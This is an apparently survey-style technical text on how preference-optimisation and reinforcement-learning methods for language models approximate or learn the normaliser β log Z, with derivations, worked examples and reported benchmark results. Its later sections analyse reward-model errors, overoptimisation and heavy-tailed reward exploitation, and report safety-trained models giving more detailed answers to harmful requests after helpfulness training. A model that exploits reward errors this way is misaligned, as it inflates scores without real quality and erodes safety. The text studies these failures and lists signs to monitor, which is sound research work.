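*S-SPPO* (2026) describes rounds in which the current policy generates K responses to each prompt and an existing reward model labels winners and losers among them. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives the loss for one winner and one loser with the normaliser included. If the normaliser term is 1/2, the targets for β·ℓ are +1/2 and −1/2. Cal-DPO's two extra terms have the same targets, so the two methods make the same approximation.

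The constant 1/2 is the average win rate of a policy against itself. As shown in the first section, β log Z equals the average reward plus β·KL(π_ref ‖ π_tilt), so the constant is too low by the second term. If responses A to D follow the Bradley-Terry model, their win rates against the reference policy are 0.35, 0.56, 0.75 and 0.88. At β = 1, the correct constant is 0.51, so 1/2 is very close. At β = 0.1, the correct constant is 0.65. Response B should then fall to 0.40 times its old probability, but SPPO's target makes it 1.9 times as likely. The target probabilities of the four responses add up to 4.6 instead of 1.

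SPPO still performed well. Wu and colleagues used 60,000 prompts and a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4-Turbo, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a length-corrected win rate of 28.5%, a gain of more than 11 points, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 38.8%. The Mistral model also beat versions trained by repeated DPO on several benchmarks. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much the constant matters.

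*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces general preference optimisation (GPO), which replaces the win rate with average log-odds. Its preference model represents each response as a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest case, two numbers place each response on a plane, and the log-odds that one response beats another depend on the angle between them. Three responses at distance 1 from the origin and 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that cycle would predict 50% for every pair. The preference model runs once per response, whereas models that read two responses together must run once per pair.

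According to Zhang, GPO's practical loss sets the normaliser to zero. Zero is again the average of the signal, because the log-odds of y₁ over y₂ are the negative of those of y₂ over y₁. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, setting the normaliser to zero has the same effect as replacing β log Z with the average reward. The table shows this for the four responses at β = 1.

| Response | Correct ℓ | ℓ with the average reward (0.75) in place of β log Z |
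|---|---|---|
| A | −1.23 | −0.75 |
| B | −0.23 | +0.25 |
| C | +0.77 | +1.25 |
| D | +1.77 | +2.25 |
| Sum of target probabilities | 1.00 | 1.62 |

(Moonshot AI used an average of sampled rewards in the same way to train its Kimi models.)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), which approximates the normaliser one token at a time. A token's advantage is the change in expected final reward from writing that token instead of a typical one. A second network, the value network, helps to estimate it. APA trains each token's log-ratio to match its advantage divided by β, with the local normaliser set to 1. Advantages average zero under the policy that generated the responses, so the true normaliser is close to 1 if that policy is still close to the reference and the advantages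 are much smaller than β.

But the errors always have the same sign, so they add up over a response. If the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.02 and β is 0.1, the value used in the paper, the log normaliser is about 0.02 per token. That is negligible for one token, but over 200 tokens it adds up to 4, a factor of 55 in the target probability.

In experiments that used fresh responses from the current policy, APA reached higher rewards than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, from the same amount of data. Performance dropped significantly on a fixed dataset, and Zhu, Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to the data's limited coverage.

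Zhang shows that an error in the normaliser shifts the expected gradient by the error times the average gradient of log π over the training responses. This average is zero when the responses come from the current policy, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. It generally isn't zero on old data, so a wrong constant biases the gradient. Using a constant for the normaliser is therefore much safer with responses sampled from the current policy.

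### Making it exact

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), from Matrenok and colleagues, uses the quantile as the reward. Its uniform distribution over reference responses (if there are no ties) gives the normaliser a formula:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β·(exp(1/β) − 1).

The method has three steps:

1. Draw between 1 and 20 responses per prompt from the reference policy and score them.
2. Score each training response, and compute its quantile q among the reference scores.
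3. Train the policy with the loss [q − β·log Z − β·ℓ(y)]².

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is 0.77, so responses above the 0.77 quantile should become more likely and those below it less likely. The target log-ratio for the best response is (1 − 0.77)/0.1 = 2.3, which multiplies its probability by 10. The median response's target is −2.7, which multiplies its probability by 0.07.

| β | Break-even quantile | Factor for the best response | Factor for the median response |
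|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 0.003 | 0.98 | 333 | practically 0 |

For small β, the largest possible gain is 1/β. Matrenok and colleagues use the shorter formula 1 + β log β for β log Z, which is accurate to five decimal places at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5 it gives 0.65, while the full formula gives the correct value of 0.58.

These targets use one response at a time, which avoids the problem with pairs of good responses. At β = 0.1, responses at the 0.95 and 0.85 quantiles have targets of +1.8 and +0.8, so both become more likely.

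One can also transform the quantile q with a function f, which makes the normaliser the integral of exp(f(q)/β) from 0 to 1. With f(q) = log q, the normaliser is β/(1 + β), and the optimal policy has exactly the distribution of best-of-n with n = 1 + 1/β, so β = 0.1 gives best-of-11. In preliminary experiments, the log version did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

#### What can go wrong

The exact formula, which assumes uniform quantiles, fails when many responses tie. Suppose 95% of reference answers fail a test and 5% pass. Every failing answer scores at least as high as 95% of the reference answers, so its quantile is 0.95. With β = 0.1, the uniform formula gives it a target log-ratio of +1.8, and training would make failing answers six times as likely. The correct β log Z for these two quantiles is 0.953, which leaves failing answers almost unchanged and makes passing ones 1.6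 times as likely. At this β, the uniform formula gives last-place responses a target with the wrong sign whenever more than 77% of reference responses tie for last place. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate normaliser for rewards with only a few possible values, which is the one that should be used for pass-or-fail tasks.

QRPO also leaves some noise in the target, because its normaliser is exact but its quantile is estimated from a few samples. Matrenok and colleagues show that, for normally distributed rewards and β of 0.1 or less, the target is far less noisy than it would be if they kept the original reward and estimated Z by sampling.

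#### Results

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and chose each method's settings on separate validation data. The fourth method was SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for response length. The chat columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The LeetCode column gives the average share of test cases passed by the model's programs.

| Method | LeetCode, Llama | Chat, Llama on Magpie-Air | Chat, Llama on UltraFeedback | Chat, Mistral on Magpie-Air | Chat, Mistral on UltraFeedback |
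|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9% | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 26.1% | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| SimPO | 22.3% | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| QRPO | 32.7% | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO led clearly with the Llama model and was about level with the best alternative on Mistral. On LeetCode, it beat DPO by 2.5 points, with spreads of 1.0 and 1.4 points, so the evidence for its lead is moderate. The paper attributes this lead to the other methods losing information when they turn test results into preferences. Information loss alone doesn't explain the ranking, though, because REBEL uses the size of the reward difference and still did worse than DPO, which uses only its sign.

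For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, log-ratios rose with response length under DPO and SimPO but not under QRPO or REBEL. But on UltraFeedback, the length correction lowered QRPO's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%, which suggests that its answers there were long.

More reference samples helped most when the reference model had written the training responses. The better source of training responses depended on β. At β = 0.1, the reference model's own responses overtook a stronger model's with relatively few reference samples per prompt. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best results overall, and the reference model's own responses needed many samples to come close. The best Magpie-Air models used a single reference score per prompt, and the best UltraFeedback models used three.

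The choice of data therefore matters as much as the number of samples. Reference responses can also serve as training responses, so a larger sample can provide more training data.

### Learning it with a network

Z depends only on the prompt (for a fixed reference policy, reward and β), so a second network can learn to predict it. Direct reward optimisation (DRO, 2024) does this. Matrenok and colleagues describe it as the same squared regression, with the policy and the normaliser learned together:

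L = [r(x, y) − V(x) − β·ℓ(y)]²,

where the value network's output V(x) stands for β log Z(x). For a given policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − β·ℓ over the training responses to that prompt. With one response per prompt, V could fit each prompt perfectly and leave nothing for the policy to learn. The method relies on the network being unable to memorise every prompt and having to generalise from similar ones.

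DRO can train on single responses with any kind of score, including old data, but it needs a second model that has to adjust as the first one changes. Matrenok and colleagues think this makes the method less simple and less stable. They left DRO out of their experiments, partly because it had no open implementation.

Learning the normaliser also leaves the level of the log-ratios undetermined. If ℓ fell by 5 for every training response, V could rise by 5β and the loss would stay the same. Only fixing the normaliser at a constant or using its exact value prevents this.

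#### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply a learned normaliser to mathematics and coding. A small three-layer network reads the language model's average internal representation of the prompt and outputs log Z. The loss is called trajectory balance and comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects in proportion to their reward. In the notation used here, it is

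[log Z(x) + ℓ(y) − r(x, y)/β]²,

which is the same regression divided by β². The paper multiplies the reward by 15, equivalent to β = 0.067.

The loss as written gave exploding gradients on reasoning responses, which can run to 8,000 tokens, so FlowRL divides ℓ by the number of tokens. It also standardises the rewards within each group of eight responses, as GRPO does. It weights older responses by the ratio of their probability under the current policy to their probability under the policy that generated them, and clips that ratio.

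| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| 32-billion-parameter model | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL also did best on all three coding benchmarks, with 37.4% on LiveCodeBench against 35.1% for PPO. But on the AMC 2023 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model got 54.5% right with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions as nearly twice as diverse as PPO's.

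Matching the tilted distribution probably does not explain these gains. Dividing ℓ by length changes the target, so the optimum is no longer the tilted policy. Because the standardised rewards average zero in each group, the best-fitting log Z is minus the average log-ratio per token, which is close to zero. Without the division by length, log Z would be 14.3 for a problem that the model solves half the time. With the division, the network in effect learns a small baseline, and the update resembles GRPO's while the log-ratios are small.

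The ablations in the main text vary β and the weighting of older responses. Without the weighting, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. None of these ablations removes the network that learns log Z. A test with log Z fixed at zero would show whether the learned normaliser contributes anything.

### Solving for it within the regression

The network isn't necessary when each prompt has several responses. For a given policy, the intercept c that minimises the sum of [r_i − c − β·ℓ_i]² over a group is the group average of r_i − β·ℓ_i. Solving for an unwanted parameter exactly at each step and then training the rest is what statisticians call profiling. One version of trajectory balance uses this group average instead of a network.

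With two responses, the profiled loss is exactly half of REBEL's, and with larger groups it compares all pairs at once. Because its average contains no exponentials, it avoids the very high variance of estimating Z from samples. Like REBEL, it doesn't fix the level of the log-ratios in the group, although fresh samples from the current policy will show any probability that has moved to other responses.

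Zhang works out what the profiled intercept converges to in a large sample. The framework, KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), uses the policy that generated the responses as the reference. The intercept is

c = average reward + β·KL(π_ref ‖ π).

At the start of training, the KL term is zero, so c is the average reward, which is 0.75 for the four responses at β = 1. When the policy is halfway to its target, meaning it is the tilted policy for β = 2, c is 0.86. At the optimum, c is 1.23, which equals β log Z. Profiling therefore starts with the same approximation as GPO and corrects it as the policy moves.

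This method needs at least two responses per prompt. With only one, the average of r − β·ℓ equals its single value, so the loss is always zero. Estimating log Z from the same response doesn't help, because the estimate of β log Z then equals that response's reward, and the target is zero whatever the reward was. Needing several responses is a serious limitation for AI agents, whose episodes can take minutes each.

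#### One token at a time

Zhang's solution is to profile at every token. The signal is the token's advantage, which averages zero, so the intercept is just β times the KL divergence between two next-token distributions. No extra responses are needed. The advantage would normally require a value network, but Zhang proves that the final reward can replace it without changing the expected gradient. A training step works as follows:

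1. Draw one complete response and record the probabilities with which the generating policy chose its tokens.
2. At each position, draw one or more extra tokens from the generating policy's next-token distribution, without continuing the text from them.
3. Give the token in the response the weight R − β·ℓ, where R is the final reward and ℓ is that token's log-ratio.
4. Raise the log-probability of that token and lower the average log-probability of the extra tokens, in proportion to the weight.

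If R is 1, β is 0.1 and a token has become twice as likely, its weight is 0.93. The weight shrinks as the policy moves. The extra tokens must be independent of the response, because reusing the response's own token would make the two parts of step 4 cancel.

Zhang proves that the expected update is the exact gradient of the token-level objective, even when an agent's tools return random results. If the model can represent the target policy, that policy is the objective's only minimum. The proofs assume bounded rewards and lengths, exact records of the probabilities used to generate the responses, and no filtering of responses by outcome. Versions that use less computation keep only the most likely tokens and merge the rest. They underestimate the KL term, and adding a constant to all the rewards can then change the update, so the prompt offset matters again.

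The token-level target is generally not the tilted policy, because advantages use average rewards. In the earlier example, opening P ends with a reward of 6 or −6, and opening Q always ends with 4. At β = 1, the tilted policy chooses P 79% of the time, while the token-level target chooses it 2% of the time. The token-level target may be preferable for a cautious agent.

KLPO's main text contains no experiments, and Zhang lists large-scale evaluation as a next step. The results so far are mathematical statements about expected gradients. They don't show that the noise from a single response is low enough for stable training.

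### Choosing an objective

The best choice of objective usually depends on the available data. With human comparisons and no reward model, DPO is the simplest choice, as long as someone monitors the average log-ratio of the preferred responses during training. If it falls well below zero, Cal-DPO's extra terms or a limit on the gap are worth trying. For scored responses from an existing dataset, QRPO has the best evidence, if the scores rarely tie. When the policy generates fresh groups of responses anyway, the group average is a natural choice and works with pass-or-fail rewards.

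To test a fixed value c used in place of β log Z, one can sample responses to a prompt from the reference model and average exp((r − c)/β). If c is correct, the expected average is 1, and the chance of getting 10 or more is at most 10%. An average above 10 on many prompts therefore means c is too low. A small average is only weak evidence about c, because the sample can miss the rare responses that contribute most of Z.

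| Method | In place of β log Z | Needed for each prompt | Reward | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Cancels | One comparison | Preferences | Level and size of the gap are open |
| REBEL | Cancels | Two scored responses | Any score | Level is open |
| Cal-DPO | 0, with rewards of ±1/2 | One comparison | Preferences | Targets are too high for good responses |
| SPPO | 1/2 | Several responses from the current policy | Win rates, including cycles | Constant is too low when β is small |
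| GPO | 0 | Several responses from the current policy | Log-odds, including cycles | Constant is too low when β is small |
| APA | 0 at each token | One fresh response, plus a value network | Any score | Drops on old data |
| QRPO | Exact formula | One response and 1 to 20 reference scores | Scores with few ties | Ignores margins |
| DRO | Network | One scored response | Any score | Second model to train |
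| FlowRL | Network | Eight recent responses | Any score | Target is not the tilted policy |
| Group average | Average of r − β·ℓ | Two or more scored responses | Any score | Fails with one response |
| Token-level KLPO | KL term at each token | One response with recorded token probabilities | Any score | No experiments in the main text |

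## How errors in scores and normalisers affect reinforcement learning

An error in the normaliser shifts the target for every response to a prompt by the same amount, while an error in a score affects only that response's target. Reinforcement learning can often tolerate the shared error, depending mainly on where the training responses come from.

### When a constant error cancels

Suppose we train a policy by regression with a constant c in place of β log Z. If the responses come from a policy μ, the expected training step is proportional to

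E_{y ~ μ}[(r(x, y) − c − β·ℓ(y))·∇log π(y|x)],

where ℓ is the log-ratio and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. As Zhang showed, an error in c drops out of this step when the responses come from the current policy, because the average of ∇log π is then

Σ_y π(y|x)·∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

With old responses, or responses from another model, the error in c remains. If c is too low, training also pushes the policy to imitate the responses in the data, whether they are good or bad. If c is too high, training pushes the policy away from all of them.

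In the four-response example, using the average reward instead of β log Z gave B a positive target instead of a negative one, so training on a dataset containing only B would raise B's probability when it should lower it. With fresh samples from the policy, A, C and D get the same extra weight as B, and the effects of that extra weight cancel on average.

Adding a constant to every response's weight leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but the constant's contributions don't cancel exactly in any one batch, so a large constant adds a lot of noise. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, encountered this problem with FRPO, a method that trains a policy to keep its reward through later fine-tuning. In its raw form, FRPO gives every response a negative weight, and the weights in a group average −λ, where λ plays a role similar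 to β. Unless λ was added to every weight, the model's output turned to gibberish. At λ = 0.2, the main setting for safety training, the constant is about three times the standard deviation of the rewards late in training.

### Replacing the normaliser with the average reward

For Kimi K1.5 and K2, Moonshot AI replaced β log Z with the average reward. This approximation is accurate only when β is large, but training usually uses a small β. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* derives the objective that this substitution optimises when the reference is the policy that generated the responses.

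Write w for the factor by which a response's probability changes. The exact normaliser gives β·log w = r − β·log Z. With the average reward r̄ instead, no policy can meet all the targets, because the probabilities would sum to more than 1. The best achievable fit satisfies

β·log w + κ·w = r − r̄,

where κ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The term κ·w acts as a brake that gets stronger as a response's probability rises. The same equation describes the policy that maximises

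E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (κ/2)·χ²(π ‖ π_ref),

where χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over reference responses. The approximation therefore adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. For pass-or-fail rewards and small β, κ is close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so some of the penalty remains even as β goes to zero.

Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. The table shows the optimal update with each constant, assuming unlimited samples.

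| β | Constant | Correct responses | Failed responses | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Exact normaliser | × 20.0 | × 7·10⁻⁴³ | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | Average reward | × 19.9 | × 0.0065 | 99.4% |
| 0.05 | Exact normaliser | × 20.0 | × 4·10⁻⁸ | Almost 100% |
| 0.05 | Average reward | × 14.8 | × 0.27 | 74% |

At β = 0.01, the average reward scales failed responses by about exp(−0.05/0.01), or exp(−5), whereas the exact normaliser scales them by about 20·exp(−100). A policy that always succeeded would incur a KL penalty of 0.03 and an unintended χ² penalty of about 0.44.

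The difference shrinks on easier problems. With a 50% success rate and β = 0.01, using the average reward scales failures by about exp(−50), which is effectively zero. The approximation is therefore most conservative on problems with few successes, where a small group of samples is least informative.

#### The experiments

The researchers trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The gap between rewards is twice that in the table above, so β = 0.02 here corresponds to 0.01 there. In each round, the model generated 16 responses to each of 512 problems and trained on them for 16 steps, so most steps used responses from a slightly outdated policy. The researchers tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 attempts per problem.

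| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.80% | 32.24% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 13.75% | 43.96% |
| Fresh responses at every step | 18.49% | Not reported |
| Average reward, best β | 19.58% | 44.01% |

Using the average reward clearly beat GRPO on both models, but much of that lead seems to come from working well with outdated responses. On the smaller model, an ordinary policy gradient with fresh responses came within 1.1 points of it. That gap is smaller than the effect of changing β, since the three values tried on that model gave 19.58%, 17.55% and 19.58%. On the larger model, GSPO matched it.

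Speed is a firmer advantage. Generating responses in large batches made training about 4.5 times faster per token than generating them for every step.

The most informative comparison replaced only the average reward in the loss with a sampled estimate of β log Z. Training became highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β.

The weights on individual responses may explain this. At the start of a round, each response's weight is its reward minus the constant, which is calculated from the other 15 responses. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.01, the weights are as follows.

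| Successes in 16 | Constant | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average reward | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | Sampled normaliser | 1.00 | −0.97 | −13.6 |
| 4 | Average reward | 0.80 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | Sampled normaliser | 0.02 | −0.99 | −11.8 |

With four successes, the sampled normaliser gives the correct answers almost no credit, so training works almost entirely by making the failures less likely. Both constants give the same expected step as long as the policy hasn't changed. But the sampled normaliser relies on large negative weights cancelling out, much like FRPO without its added constant.

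A better estimate of Z might not have helped. If the true success rate is 25%, the exact normaliser gives weights of 0.01 and −0.99, almost the same as the sampled normaliser gives. The paper attributes the instability to estimation error, and its simulations show larger target errors when successes are rare and there are few samples. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of estimation error from the effect of the exact targets' harshness. A run with a normaliser computed from several hundred stored responses per problem would help to separate them.

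According to the paper's error bounds, the average reward is better with fewer than about 1/p samples, and the sampled normaliser can be better with more. The paper suggests adjusting β to each prompt's success rate, but leaves this for future work.

### When a rough normaliser is good enough

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, which checks proofs automatically. Their target is the original model with all incorrect proofs removed, which is the tilted policy in the limit of small β. The target's normaliser is the original model's success rate.

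They estimated it from the four responses already sampled for each training step and, in a separate run, from 128 stored responses per problem. The larger sample gave no clear advantage.

Their loss explains why it might not. Each response's weight is its average-adjusted value of

(π_base(y|x)·v(y) / (Z·π(y|x)))^(1−α),

where v is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance between accuracy (near 1) and variety (near 0). Z is a common factor in all the weights for a problem, so an error in it changes the size of the step but not its direction. If Z is too low by a factor of 2, the weights are 1.7 times too large at α = 0.25 and almost exactly right at α = 0.999.

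The worst estimate of Z is zero, which occurs when none of the four proofs is correct. It does no harm, because all four responses then have the same weight before adjustment and subtracting the average leaves nothing to train on. If one of four succeeds on a problem with a true success rate of 5%, the estimate is 0.25 instead of 0.05. At α = 0.25, this makes the step about 3.3 times smaller, which is an error on the side of caution. Kruszewski and colleagues also put a floor of 0.0001 under Z and capped the value at 10 before averaging, which limits the damage from very low estimates.

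#### The jackknife correction

FRPO's objective is the normaliser in log form, −λ·log E_π[exp(−r/λ)], which depends mostly on the lowest-scoring responses. For a suitable λ, this equals, up to a constant, the lowest average reward the policy could have after fine-tuning that keeps it within a given KL distance of where it started. Because the normaliser depends on the policy being trained, bias in its estimate affects the gradient and doesn't cancel.

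The jackknife removes the leading part of this bias, about −v/(2G) for G responses whose exponentials have relative variance v, by also computing the estimate with each response left out in turn:

corrected log Z = G·log Ẑ − (G − 1)·(average of the G leave-one-out estimates).

Multiplying the full estimate by G makes its bias −v/2, and multiplying the leave-one-out estimates by G − 1 gives them the same bias. The subtraction cancels this term and leaves a bias that shrinks as 1/G².

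Sabbaghi and colleagues trained with groups of eight, and the reward curves looked the same with and without the correction, but after later fine-tuning the uncorrected model lost more reward and gave more harmful answers. The similar curves are unsurprising because the rewards had a standard deviation of only about 0.07 late in training. If they were roughly normal, the bias in log Z at λ = 0.2 would be below 0.01. The difference after fine-tuning is harder to explain, and one comparison is weak evidence.

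The jackknife is much less reliable when rare successes dominate the sum. For 16 pass-or-fail responses with a 5% success rate and β = 0.1, it raises the average estimate of log Z from 4.2 to 6.4, closer to the true value of 7.0. But the corrected estimate is 13.1 for a group with one success, even though log Z can't exceed 10, and it is still 0 for a group with no successes.

Precision matters most when the normaliser sets individual targets and r/β varies widely. In the FRPO example, r/λ had a standard deviation of about 0.35, whereas for rewards of ±1 at β = 0.02, r/β differs by 100 between a correct and a wrong answer.

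### Using the normaliser to measure difficulty

*Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned normaliser to choose which prompts to train on. Its method, PACED-RL, trains a small network to predict log Z from the prompt, as FlowRL does, but the reference policy is π_old, which generated the latest responses. The network's best output, multiplied by β, equals the average reward plus β·KL(π_old ‖ π), which is the intercept Zhang derived for the group average.

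The measured KL term stayed below 0.004, so with rewards of 0 and 1, this value is close to the policy's current success rate on that prompt. Before each training step, PACED-RL predicts this rate for all of the roughly 40,000 prompts and trains on the 128 closest to 50%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the predictions took 0.035 seconds of a 308-second step.

The network learns the average reward, despite the paper's name for it. At β = 0.05, the true β log Z is 0.85 for a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time and 0.97 for one that it solves half the time. A network that had learned the true normaliser would give both problems high values, which would be badly wrong as success rates. The method works because the policy stays close to the one that generated the responses.

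| Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Responses generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.1% | 37.2% | 1 |
| FlowRL | 27.1% | 36.5% | 1 |
| LILO, which tests extra prompts before choosing | 31.2% | 40.1% | 4 |
| PACED-RL | 32.1% | 40.1% | 1 |

PACED-RL usefully matches LILO with a quarter of the responses, but not all of the gain comes from choosing prompts. It also reuses earlier correct answers, favouring prompts where the predicted success rate was least accurate. Without this reuse, the smaller model's average was 30.2%. The paper reports each method's best checkpoint on these same benchmarks, so all the figures are probably somewhat high.

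Kim and colleagues also replaced FlowRL's network with a group average. The resulting model learned faster and reached higher accuracy than FlowRL, so the network gave no benefit as a normaliser in that test. But unlike a group average, the network can estimate the normaliser before the policy has generated any responses.

### Errors in the score

In the tilted policy, a score that is too high by e multiplies a response's probability by exp(e/β) relative to equally good responses. Subtracting a group average can't remove this error, because the other responses to the prompt don't share it, as they would an error in the normaliser.

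Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates one in 1,000 responses from the reference policy by 1 point. The tilted policy produces an overrated response 0.3% of the time at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the average learned reward has risen by nearly a point with no improvement in quality. If the overrated responses were instead worse than the others, quality would fall as the learned reward rose, which is overoptimisation.

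Underrating the same rare responses would do very little harm, since the policy would lose only 0.1% of its responses. Random errors in a reward model therefore don't average out under optimisation.

Optimising a score that contains errors can still improve quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the tilted policy's average quality rises by 1/β and its average error by 0.25/β. Lowering β therefore keeps improving quality, and 80% of the increase in score comes from better quality.

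#### Heavy-tailed errors

That reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that the chance of overrating a reference response by more than t points is 1/t². Responses overrated by more than a million points have a total probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. A policy that raises that probability to 10⁻⁵, and otherwise copies the reference policy, gains at least 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 10⁻⁵·log(10⁷), or 0.00016.

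Choosing even rarer responses gives the same gain in score for a smaller KL divergence, so no value of β prevents it. The normaliser is infinite, so the tilted policy doesn't exist. Despite its higher score, the new policy is no better than the old one, because 99.999% of its responses are the same.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also showed that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty can make true quality as high as one likes. The tails they measured in existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors. The theorem therefore shows a limit on what a KL penalty can guarantee, but it isn't evidence that current reward models fail in this way.

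Training might also fail to find such a policy for practical reasons. A response with a probability of 10⁻¹² won't appear in the training samples unless the policy moves towards it for other reasons. Limiting the reward to a fixed range also rules out infinite tails. Sabbaghi and colleagues did this by passing their helpfulness scores through a logistic function. But the example with one overrated response in 1,000 needed an error of only 1 point, so limiting the range isn't enough when β is small.

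A χ² penalty protects better than a KL penalty. The policy in the heavy-tailed example has a χ² divergence of about 100, despite its tiny KL divergence. In general, a policy can raise the average error by at most the square root of χ² times the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. The average-reward approximation may therefore limit some reward errors as well as normaliser errors. The experiments with this approximation used automatically checked answers, so they don't test this.

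### Calibrating against human demonstrations

Another way to limit overoptimisation is to stop rewarding scores above a human level. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the reward with

−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_demo))²,

where y_demo is a human-written response to the same prompt. The policy gets the highest reward for matching the demonstration's score and loses reward for exceeding it. Because both scores are for the same prompt, the prompt offset cancels.

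One experiment used Llama 2 7B to continue Wikipedia passages. The reward was the text's average log-probability per token under the original model. Maximising this directly produced repetitive text with a log-probability of −0.19, higher than the human text's. With the demonstration-based reward, the model's log-probabilities matched those of human text, even for passages much longer than those in training. Its naturalness score, given by a language-model judge, rose from 0.20 to 0.32.

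In a second experiment, the model completed positive film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Directly maximising the reward without a KL penalty produced text with nearly the highest possible reward but a naturalness score close to zero. A carefully tuned KL penalty could match the distribution of scores for human reviews, but small changes in the penalty's coefficient β had drastic effects. The demonstration-based reward also matched this distribution, and it has no β to tune.

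The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it doesn't reward the policy for writing better responses than the demonstrations. Because it matches scores rather than quality, nonsense that the reward model overrates at 3 points gets the same full reward as a demonstration that scores 3. The experiments were small and used older models, but comparing scores with those of human responses is still a simple way to notice when training has gone past the range where evidence supports the reward model's scores.

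### A learned reward that rises while safety falls

A more recent experiment by Sabbaghi and colleagues shows that raising one learned score can damage something the score doesn't measure. They took language models already trained for safety and trained them further with GRPO on 15,000 prompts, using a learned helpfulness reward. The responses became much longer, and the models gave more detailed answers to harmful requests. Safety scores fell for all the models. Smaller values of λ in the earlier FRPO training preserved more safety but gave slightly lower helpfulness.

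This shows that a rising reward curve is little evidence about qualities the reward model doesn't measure, even when the starting model was good at them. It isn't strictly overoptimisation, since helpfulness itself may have improved.

### Signs to monitor during training

The reward curve alone doesn't show whether the responses are improving or the policy is getting better at exploiting the reward model. Several other measurements are available from the training run or take few extra samples.

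| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a group add up to a large negative number | The constant is too high for most responses | Repeat the run with the average reward as the constant |
| The lowest log-ratio falls sharply within one round | Extreme targets for failed responses | Raise β or use the average reward |
| Entropy rises sharply and text becomes random | Training pushes down nearly every response | Look for a missing baseline |
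| Entropy falls and answers become near-copies | The policy is concentrating on a few responses | Measure success over many attempts |
| Length rises with the learned reward | Length bias, or a real need for longer answers | Compare responses of similar length |
| Scores rise well above those of human responses | Overrated responses | Ask people to judge the highest-scoring ones |

(Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible tokens.)

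A model can lose variety even when the reward is correct. In the theorem-proving experiments of Kruszewski and colleagues, Lean checked every proof. GRPO raised the success rate of a single attempt from 55.3% to 70.0%, but the share of problems with at least one correct proof in 256 attempts fell from 86.5% to 81.0%. Training at α = 0.25 gave 62.0% and 88.5% on the same two measures. Tracking both figures is therefore useful for anyone who plans to draw many responses from the trained model.

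The KL divergence from the starting model is worth logging per token, so that changes in length don't hide changes in behaviour. In 48 fine-tuning runs, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that helpfulness collapsed beyond about 0.3 per token. That figure comes from supervised fine-tuning on instructions and school mathematics, so reaching it in reinforcement learning is a reason to inspect the model, but helpfulness could also collapse below it.

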